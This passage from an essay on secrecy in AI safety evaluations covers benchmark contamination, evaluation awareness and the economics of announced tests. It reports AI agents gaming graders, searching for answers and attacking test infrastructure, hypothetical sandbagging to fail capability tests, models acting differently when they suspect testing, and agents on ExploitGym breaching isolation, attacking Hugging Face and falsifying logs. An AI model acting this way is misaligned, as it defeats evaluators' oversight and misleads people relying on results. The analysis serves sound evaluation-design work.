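0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%.

This assumes that the memorised questions are typical of the test. If the model could have answered all of them anyway, memorising them would not help, and it would score about 39% because it sometimes garbles an answer. If it couldn't have answered any of them, it would score 59%.

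In general, the expected gain is the memorised share multiplied by how much more accurate the model is on memorised questions than on others. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only one point from memorising a fifth of the test. Contamination therefore distorts scores most on tests where models still score low, and people usually choose such tests for frontier models.

To detect this, a reviewer could publish 500 questions, hide another 500 and compare the scores. The model above would score, on average, 51% on the public half and 40% on the hidden half. For an uncontaminated model with 40% accuracy, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500), or about 3.1 points, so chance produces a gap of more than about 6 points only one time in 20. A gap of 11 points would therefore be good evidence of contamination, but a gap of under 6 can't be distinguished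 from chance. If the model had memorised a tenth of the public questions instead of a fifth, the expected gap would be 5.5 points and the reviewer would miss the contamination more often than not. If it had memorised a twentieth, the reviewer would need about 2,400 questions in each half for even a 50% chance of detecting it.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are often much smaller than this. With 100 public and 100 hidden hacking tasks, and a model that truly solves 22%, the scores on the two sets would need to differ by more than about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

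People sometimes read too much into small gaps between public and private scores. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.1% on 120 public puzzles, which were used in its design and final tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The paper cites this as evidence of limited overfitting, meaning that the system was not much over-specialised to the public puzzles. That may be true, but with 120 puzzles in each set, the scores are also compatible with a real drop of ten points on unseen puzzles, or with no drop at all. The paper's other check seems more useful. The same system scored 94.5% on an older set of puzzles that nobody had used in designing it.

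A gap between public and private scores can also appear because one set of questions is harder than the other. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, for the older puzzles, scores suggest the public evaluation set was generally easier than the private one. A model could have done better on the public puzzles without having seen any of them.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, dealt with this problem by comparing the public and private parts of their test before publishing any of it. They have released 615 of its 820 original problems and kept 205 private. They estimated each model's ability separately from each part, allowing for the difficulty of each problem. Across 47 combinations of models and settings, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did systematically better on the public part.

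All 820 problems were private until then, so none of the models could have trained on them. The result shows that the two parts are well matched, not that publishing a test is harmless. This match should make contamination easier to detect in later models.

It also shows how far the estimates can differ by chance. Among models that couldn't have seen the problems, the median gap was about 0.13 units, and one gap in 20 was larger than about 0.45. Patel and colleagues plan to flag any future model whose gap exceeds two standard errors. They report confidence intervals of about ±0.05 for the full test, which would put two standard errors of the gap at roughly 0.12 if every problem carried similar weight. If they calculate the standard error that way, their rule would have flagged about half of these models.

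Replacing a spoiled test also takes a lot of expert work. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours, so the 615 public ones took nearly 7,000.

### Evidence from frontier models and small ones

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found signs of contamination in every frontier model it tested. The company had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes, that the parameter had been added around version 4.1. If all 31 solutions came from memory, they would account for about 6 points of the model's score.

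OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the automatic tests, and had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered. Another model judged how much new information each answer contained. For the worst cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

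For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of one task from little more than its ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI didn't report how many each model remembered or how much their scores had risen as a result. A model may also recall more under determined questioning than it uses in an ordinary test.

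In the same audit, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A programmer who fixed the problem but chose another name would fail, but a model that remembered the original fix would pass. Contamination therefore helps especially on unfair tasks, and as models solve more of the fair ones, memory may explain a growing share of further improvement. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test, and stopped reporting the scores.

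OpenAI's contamination check on SWE-bench Pro, which is also public, found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. So a public test isn't necessarily badly contaminated, at least in its first year or so. But contamination affects more than one test. *Double Blind Evals* cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

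#### How much exposure it takes

People outside a company usually cannot control what goes into a frontier model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models from scratch. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Their training data included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

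Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. But the gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. The models had memorised strings of text and hadn't become better at mathematics.

*Double Blind Evals* cites this study for the claim that inflation grows with both contamination and model size. That is right, but Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text diluted the contamination, and that larger models then lost their advantage more readily.

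It's hard to know which effect would be stronger in a frontier model. MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), so 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data for the largest model in the study. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.0014%. If the proportion is what matters, accidental contamination should have little effect on a frontier model. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the SWE-bench audit shows that frontier models can reproduce some test answers despite the size of their training sets. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to much larger models.

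Rewording the questions looks like a good check for memorisation, although a frontier model might be able to adapt a remembered solution to new numbers, which these small models couldn't do. Rewording also wouldn't reveal training on look-alike questions. Schaeffer and colleagues took models that hadn't seen MATH's test problems and gave them extra training on its separate set of practice problems. The models got better at predicting the solutions to the test problems.

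### Which score the developer wants

All of this evidence concerns scores that are too high. A developer wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark, but would prefer a low one on a test for dangerous capabilities, because a low score permits release. On a safeguard test, in which the reviewer sends harmful requests and counts how many the model refuses, the developer wants a high refusal rate. The following figures are invented and based on the assumption that the affected tasks are typical.

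| Test | True rate | What the model learned from the test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | 40% correct | Answers to a fifth of the questions | 51% correct |
| Dangerous capability, by accident | 15% solved | Answers to 10 of the 100 tasks | 23% solved |
| Dangerous capability, on purpose | 30% solved | To fail 40 of the 100 tasks | 18% solved |
| Safeguards | 80% refused | To refuse half of the requests | 90% refused |

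In the invented cyber plan, the developer must hold the release if the model scores 20% or more. The accidentally contaminated model scores 23%, so the developer holds a model that should have passed. The reviewer tests its safeguards, and if they're adequate, the developer releases it after losing some time and money. The model that learned to fail scores 18%, so the developer releases it without a safeguard test, even though it can solve 30% of such tasks. If people can download the model, the developer can't take it back.

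An inflated danger score is therefore usually the less harmful error. By the same reasoning, an inflated safeguard score is the more harmful error, because a high refusal rate permits release. If the plan required a refusal rate of 85%, the model in the table would pass even though it refuses only 80% of harmful requests in general. The effect of accidental contamination on safeguard scores is harder to predict. A web page that pairs the test requests with refusals might teach a model to refuse them, while one that pairs them with helpful answers might teach it to comply.

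SWE-bench Verified shows that an inflated danger score is a realistic possibility. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software engineering tasks was a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for models acting autonomously. Memorised fixes would have made a model look more capable of this than it was, and so pushed the assessment towards caution. (The unfair tasks would have pushed it the other way.)

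Still, if false alarms happen often, people will start to ignore the threshold. Published tasks also give a developer an excuse to dismiss a real alarm. It could claim that a model which scored 23% had only memorised some answers, and the reviewer would struggle to prove otherwise. That excuse is much weaker if the tasks are new and unpublished.

Withholding the tasks also makes it harder to train a model to fail the test without weakening its other abilities. A developer that has the 100 tasks can teach the model to fail only those, while one that has only the methods would have to make it fail at capture-the-flag tasks in general. This might make the model worse at legitimate security work, which customers would notice. It might also make the model less dangerous, so the low score would be partly accurate. But the developer could also teach the model to fail only at tasks that look like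 capture-the-flag exercises, so withholding the tasks doesn't rule out this kind of cheating.

Training on safeguard tests is a little different, because developers ought to fix weaknesses that a reviewer finds. If a model answers a harmful request during a test, its developer should train it to refuse similar ones. The reviewer then needs new requests for the next test, since the old ones measure only whether the developer fixed those failures.

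### How a hidden test wears out

A test can become less reliable if a developer keeps receiving scores on it, even if the developer never sees the tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a score on held-out data is a fair estimate only if the model is independent of that data. Once a developer changes a model because of its score, the next version depends slightly on the test. A developer that keeps every change that improves the score will gradually fit the model to the test.

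Repeated testing can make scores unreliable much faster if the developer uses earlier scores to choose later versions of its model. Suppose a test has *n* questions and the developer submits *k* versions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the standard results. If the developer chooses all the versions before seeing any scores, the largest error, meaning the gap between a version's test score and its true accuracy, grows roughly as √((log *k*)/*n*). If each version can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*). These formulas omit constants, so they don't give the error in percentage points.

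An attack that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, devised shows where the difference comes from. Take a hidden test of 500 true-or-false questions and a cheat who knows nothing about the subject:

1. The cheat submits 100 sets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take a couple of points.
2. The cheat discards the sets that scored below 50%. The remaining 50 or so are slightly better than chance, with an average of about 51.8%.
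3. For each question, the cheat gives the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

The final set of answers has an expected score of about 60%, because the small advantages add up while the random errors partly cancel out. On new questions, the cheat would still get 50%. Starting with 1,000 random sets would raise the expected score on the hidden test to about 79%. If the cheat instead reported the single best random set, the expected score would be about 56% with 100 sets and 57% with 1,000.

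In practice, tests seem to last much longer than the worst case implies. Blum and Hardt examined a competition on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to make the best predictions. The 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions and saw their scores on 3,600 test items. These scores differed from those on a separate hidden set by no more than chance would explain. But *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, shows others in which the two sets of scores diverged considerably.

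One reason for the difference may be that honest competitors don't behave like the cheat. Blum and Hardt suggest that people learn little about the test if they only use the score to check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that competitors' models tend to make similar mistakes, so another submission reveals less than a random one would. The number of possible answers also matters. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, a test with 50,000 images and 1,000 categories, and their best method gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 submissions.

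The older ARC puzzles are a harder case to judge. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the organisers used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores. With *k* a hundred times larger than *n*, the worst-case formula offers no protection. Each puzzle has too many possible answers for random guessing to work, but competitors could still learn which changes to their systems helped on those 100 puzzles in particular.

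Having many possible answers protects a test for dangerous capabilities even less. It makes a score hard to raise by guessing, but any wrong answer will do for a developer that wants a low score. The developer only has to keep the changes to its training that lower the score.

Reviewers can keep a hidden test reliable for longer by revealing less about each result. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder method, a competitor receives a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise sees the old score again. The worst-case error in the reported scores then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Dwork and colleagues propose a method for analysts who also have their own training data. If a result on the training data does not differ noticeably from the result on the hidden data, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives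 the hidden-data result with random noise added.

In the invented plan, the reviewer could tell the developer only whether the model had solved at least 20 tasks. That answer carries at most one bit of information, whereas a score out of 100 has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Limiting the number of runs would also limit how much the developer learns. The reviewer would have to withhold the exact score and the outcome of each task from the public too, at least until it retires the tasks.

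## Test recognition, answer-seeking and dangerous test content

A reviewer would have reasons to hide parts of a test even if no developer trained a model on it. The model might recognise the test and change its behaviour, or find the answers while taking it. The tasks might also help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions with AI models, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the person seemed to genuinely need the answer. A record's score was the share of these questions for which the model's answer indicated a test.

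In random pairs of one test record and one ordinary record, the weakest models gave the test record the higher score about 76% of the time (counting a tie as half), and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. Li and colleagues based their method on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who reported figures of up to 83% overall and 95% for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The two studies used different records, so the increase from 83% to 89% doesn't measure progress.

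Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. In a separate experiment that used only ordinary coding sessions, six models wrongly answered "test" about half the time. The scores depended partly on which model had written the replies in the session, so the models were reacting to writing style as well as to signs of a test. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

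Recognition distorts a score only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it thinks someone is testing it, and 70% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test conversations, it refuses

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

of the harmful requests in the test. If it also suspects a test in 20% of real conversations, it refuses 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75% in real use. A plan that required a refusal rate of 85% would let this model through. The gap of 17.5 points is the difference in how often the model suspects a test (70 points) multiplied by the difference in its behaviour (25 points). If its behaviour differed by only 2 points, the gap would be 1.4 points, even though the model would be just as good at spotting tests.

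Studies disagree about how much models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more often, which inflated their safety scores. The link could partly be a coincidence, since a blatantly harmful request looks like a test and is easy to refuse. But the paper also cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal representations of being tested and found that this changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

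Both could be right if there are several kinds of awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think about tests in different ways, with different effects on behaviour, so a single rate is misleading. For example, a model that thinks a test measures its capabilities seems more likely to comply, which would make it look less safe rather than safer.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

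#### Whether publication makes recognition more likely

A model that has read published scenarios could recognise a particular test. Published methods might make a model suspicious of a wider range of tasks. For example, if it has read that reviewers often give models access to someone's emails, it might suspect that any task involving emails is a test.

No experiment seems to separate these two effects. Li and colleagues compared tests with ordinary use, not published tests with unpublished ones. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on a description of an invented test, another on the description plus some sample scenarios, and a third on unrelated text. They could then measure how often each copy recognised new scenarios of the same kind. Until someone does this, we can only guess whether publishing methods alone makes models more suspicious.

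The indirect evidence suggests that models can often recognise a test without having read about it:

- *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova, who found that a common way of detecting awareness inside a model mostly picks up the format of the prompt. When she separated format from context, some real recognition remained.
- In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. Despite some precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.
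- The share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training, according to figures from Anthropic that Li and colleagues cite.

Training data also includes years of papers and news stories about AI tests, so hiding the methods of one more plan would probably make little difference. The case for hiding scenarios is stronger, because a scenario contains names and details that a model can match exactly, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that frontier models can recall such details. Reviewers can also make their scenarios more realistic, which should help whether or not they publish anything.

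### Agents that look up the answers

A model with internet access can cheat on a public test even if the test is newer than the model's training data. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described how CAISI had searched the logs of its past tests for cheating. An AI tool flagged suspicious logs, and people checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

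Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into two categories. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the solution, such as a walkthrough on a website. In grader gaming, the model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the task as intended.

| Test | Type of cheating | Logs with a successful cheat (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
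| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (exploiting known vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to change a release decision, but they are averages over old and new models. CAISI found four cases on Cybench in which a model used a solution from the internet. Three were by GPT-5 and one was by o3, both among the more capable models in the logs. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and none of the guesses worked.

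CAISI's instructions were partly at fault. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it hadn't told models that they couldn't look up answers to Cybench tasks. It has since clarified its rules, and it now runs programming tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to approved sites and software package installation. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent every leak, though. Agents also found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that was mistakenly accessible in the test environment.

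AISI's findings look more alarming, partly because it counted attempts as well as successes. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests without being prompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the test. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert.

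More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore manually reviews the logs for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results.

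Suppose a model tested under the invented cyber plan, which has a threshold of 20 tasks, solves 17 tasks properly and gets another four by cheating. If the four count, the developer holds the release, and if they don't, it may go ahead. Copying an answer from a website shows very little hacking ability, so it seems reasonable to exclude those tasks. But a model that gets the answer by breaking into the reviewer's own systems has shown the kind of ability the plan is about. The plan should therefore include a rule for counting such cases.

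### Agents that wanted to know how the scorer worked

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

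The cheating began mostly with agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible. They tried to get the scorer, the software that marks each attempt, to pass them anyway. Within hours, they had a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and would disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so just submitting the answers would have worked.

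METR concluded that the attackers seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and it thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The finding that nearly all the attackers wanted information about the scorer is therefore more reliable than the ranking of motives.

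The published paper seems to have discouraged the agents from using a simple cheat that would have worked, but also to have given them a reason to spend days trying to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't running. This shows that published methods can influence what agents do in a test even if the tasks are secret. It doesn't show that publishing the paper was a mistake, because agents with impossible tasks might have attacked something else. A reviewer could disclose that it checks for cheating but withhold the details. CAISI similarly suggests adding scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about.

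A reviewer therefore has to keep hidden test material from the model under test, as well as from the public and the developer. Because a confidentiality agreement doesn't restrain a model, the reviewer has to store the answers, the scoring software and the logs of earlier attempts where the agents can't reach them, even if they break out of the test environment. The reviewer also needs a copy of the current logs that the agents can't alter. About 7% of the logs METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified, although the cases METR noticed were all small-scale.

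### Dangerous and classified test content

Some test material would be risky to publish even if no model ever read it. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a reviewer might ask about the steps at which amateurs usually fail. The answers would be dangerous, and the questions alone would show an attacker which steps to worry about. An attacker may learn very little from a hacking test set on an imaginary company's network, but a test that uses an unfixed flaw in real software is dangerous until the maker releases a fix and people install it. Biological information doesn't become safe in this way, so a reviewer may never be able to publish it.

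*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, suggests publishing some of an evaluation's prompts or data and withholding the rest. It warns that openness can lead to gaming and contamination and can spread dangerous information, but that too much secrecy may make it harder to agree on which safeguards a model needs.

Publishing some questions and hiding the rest works well against memorisation, because the hidden questions still work after the others are public. It is less useful for dangerous content. If all the questions are dangerous, none can be safely published. If only some are, the reviewer will presumably publish the harmless ones, and outsiders will have to judge the test by its least important questions.

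AISI pointed out in 2024 that state bodies are uniquely placed to build national security information into their tests. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and that AI companies also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards. CAISI had already carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

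Classification could keep the tasks from the developer too, unless some of its staff have security clearance. This protects the test from a developer that might train on it, but also makes a mistaken result harder to challenge. If CAISI reported that a model had failed a classified test, the company might be unable to check whether the tasks were broken.

#### Whether "sensitive" means "weak"

A reviewer who says a test is too sensitive to publish may be telling the truth, or the test might be trivial or full of errors, or the result might embarrass someone. Outsiders can't easily tell which.

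Scores are the easiest part to publish because they don't teach anyone how to make a weapon, although an attacker might use a high score to choose which model to try. A reviewer should therefore need a better reason than the sensitivity of the tasks to withhold even the overall score. Much the same is true of general testing standards. When CAISI announced the May agreements, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards CAISI would use. Having classified tasks isn't a sufficient reason for a reviewer not to describe at least how it decides that a model has passed.

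CAISI's review of its own logs offers some support for the suspicion that secrecy hides weak tests. The highest rate of cheating, 4.8%, was on a non-public version of CVE-Bench, in which several models exploited loopholes in particular tasks. The developers of the public version independently found loopholes in theirs, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes their fixes, which CAISI then decided to adopt. However, CAISI's version included some of the public tasks, so the loopholes may not have been in the private ones. CAISI also found and published the problem itself, which suggests it was not using secrecy to protect a bad test.

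The usual reply to the objection is that reviewers with security clearance or a confidentiality agreement can check the material for everyone else. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that this can work. OpenAI gave METR a selection of about 80 logs, and then about 200 more. METR worked out that these covered only a minority of the agents' activity and said so in its draft. OpenAI eventually brought the total to about 1,300. METR learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some entries. Someone who read only a report based on the first 80 logs would probably never have known that anything was missing.

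The investigation also shows how much such a reviewer can depend on the company. OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, and the parties agreed that the quality of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could say whether it thought anything important was missing, and it reported that nothing was, except where the text noted it. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

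Cleared reviewers are therefore a good answer to the objection only if they are free to displease whoever controls access. If the test belongs to a government institute, the reviewers would also have to come from outside that institute. Without revealing any tasks, they could publish how many they examined, what share were broken, and whether they agreed that each hidden part was too dangerous to release.

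## When announcing a test improves behaviour: economic models and bank stress tests

The arguments for secrecy so far have been about keeping scores accurate, but a test also affects what a developer does beforehand. If a developer knows that a reviewer will check whether its model helps with phishing, it will probably work on phishing. If it has no idea what the reviewer will check, it might work on everything, or on nothing. Economists have studied when an examiner should reveal what a test will cover, and the US Federal Reserve has recently changed its policy on this for bank stress tests.

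### Announcing which areas a reviewer will test

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to speed traps. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police hide, drivers slow down everywhere or speed everywhere, depending on the fine.

Suppose a model has weak safeguards in 100 risk areas and the reviewer has time to test 10. Fixing an area costs the developer $2 million, and failing in a tested area costs it $15 million.

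1. If the areas are secret, each has a 10% chance of being among the 10. Leaving one unfixed costs 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 on average, which is less than 2, so the developer fixes nothing.
2. If the reviewer announces the 10 areas, leaving one of them unfixed costs 15 for certain. The developer fixes those 10 and ignores the other 90.
3. If failing costs 30 instead, leaving an area unfixed under a secret test costs 3 on average. The developer fixes all 100.
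4. If failing costs 30 and the reviewer announces the areas, the developer still fixes only 10.

In general, let *n* be the number of areas, *m* the number that the reviewer tests, *c* the cost of a fix and *K* the penalty for each failure. A secret test leads to *n* fixes if *K* > *cn*/*m* and otherwise to none. An announced test leads to *m* fixes if *K* > *c*. Announcing is better when the penalty is between *c* and *cn*/*m* (here, between 2 and 20), and secrecy is better above that.

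The best choice can differ between developers. If another company can fix each area for 1, a secret test with a penalty of 15 will lead it to fix all 100 areas. Lazear similarly concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning costly, while a vaguer standard works better for those who learn easily.

By the same arithmetic, a compromise beats both options when the penalty is 15. The reviewer publishes a list of 74 areas and says that it will test 10 of them, chosen at random. The expected penalty for leaving a listed area unfixed is then 15 × 10/74, or about 2.03, so the developer fixes all 74. The reviewer can leave the 26 least worrying areas off the list.

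Suppose any failure leads to a single hold on the release, since a release decision doesn't usually impose a separate fine for each failure. Fixing 90 areas would cost the developer 180 and give it only about a one-in-three chance of passing a secret test, so it would do better to fix either everything or nothing. It fixes everything if a hold costs more than 200. If the reviewer announces the 10 areas, the developer fixes those 10 if a hold costs more than 20.

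All of this assumes that the developer can pass only by fixing the whole area. That's plausible if the reviewer announces "phishing" and then writes new requests. If the reviewer publishes the exact requests, the developer can train its AI to refuse only those, which takes less work but doesn't make anyone safer. The economic model also fits safeguard tests better than tests for dangerous capabilities, because fixing a capability would mean removing it, and a developer may not want to remove hacking skills that its customers use for defence.

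### Hidden weights and random decisions

If a plan includes several tests, the reviewer could reveal what they are but hide how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. Under a transparent pay scheme, the worker has a reason to focus on the easier task. Uncertainty about the weights encourages a risk-averse worker to do some of both.

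Suppose a developer has 100 days to spend on safeguards, and each day adds either 1 point to its cyber score or 0.8 points to its biology score. If the overall score is the average of the two, spending every day on cyber gives 50, while dividing the time so that the two scores are equal gives about 44, so a developer seeking the highest overall score ignores biology.

Suppose that one of the tests counts for three quarters of the total, and the developer doesn't know which. Spending every day on cyber gives either 75 or 25, which still averages 50. Equal scores give 44 whichever test counts more. A developer that dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 44.

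This result depends on risk aversion, and a pass mark can make a developer behave as if it liked risk. If the pass mark is 40, equal scores always pass, and hiding the weights works well. If it's 60, equal scores always fail, but a developer that puts everything into cyber passes half the time. The developer also signs the evaluation plan, so the reviewer can't write secret weights into it. They could instead agree to draw the weights at random after the developer has handed over the model. But Ederer and colleagues find that opacity imposes more risk on the worker, and a developer that takes tests voluntarily might refuse that risk.

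Another option is to make the decision itself partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that this can improve both accuracy and efficiency when people adjust their scores to pass. In the invented cyber plan, which has a threshold of 20, suppose that a hold costs the developer 50 and that lowering the score costs 6 per point. A developer whose model would score 24 can lower the score to 19 for 30 and avoid the hold. If the chance of a hold instead rises steadily from zero at a score of 15 to 100% at 25, lowering the score by a point saves only 5 on average. Since this is less than the 6 it costs, the developer does not lower the score.

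The lottery works only if each further point taken off the score costs the developer more than the last. A filter that blocks the flags would cut the score to zero for a single payment, and if it costs 10, the developer will buy it under either rule. The reviewer also has to stick to the lottery after seeing the score, and it would struggle to explain why a lucky draw put a model that scored 24 on sale. Ordinary luck in a test already has some of the same effect, as long as the developer can't rerun the test.

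### Effort that changes only the score

A developer can raise a safeguard score by making its model safer or by making it look safer. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this kind of choice in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2020). Their running example is a student who can study or cheat, and a teacher who sees only the marks. The teacher can induce a given mix of effort only if no other mix achieves marks at least as high with less effort. If some rule that rewards higher marks can induce the mix, so can a weighted sum of the marks.

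Suppose that a day of general safety training raises a model's refusal rate on the reviewer's test by 1 point, while a day of training on look-alike requests raises it by 3. Raising the reward for a good score would then lead to more look-alike training. The reviewer could add a second test in an unfamiliar format, on which general training again adds 1 point a day and look-alike training adds nothing. General training would then raise the combined score faster if the second test had more than two thirds of the weight.

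Withholding the tasks could have the same effect without a second test. If the developer can't write close look-alikes, a day of look-alike training might add only half a point, making general training the better use of time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model therefore gives a reason to hide test material but not the weights, because the weights can influence how a developer trains only if the developer knows them.

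This assumes that the reviewer knows how much each kind of effort raises each score, which is a weak assumption. The developer probably knows this far better, and a new training technique could raise the 3 points a day to 10. The second test would then need more than 90% of the weight.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models and data from large banks to estimate how much each bank would lose in an imaginary recession. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised in February, unemployment peaks at 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. Since 2020, the projected fall in a bank's capital (roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) has helped determine its "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it has to hold.

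Bank stress tests began in the financial crisis, according to Barr's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In 2009, US authorities tested 19 institutions and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion. They published the scenario, the basic methodology and each bank's result, which helped to restore confidence. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed gave only a broad description of its later models until 2018. In 2019 it began to give more information about certain equations and show how the models treated hypothetical loans, but it still didn't reveal the models in full.

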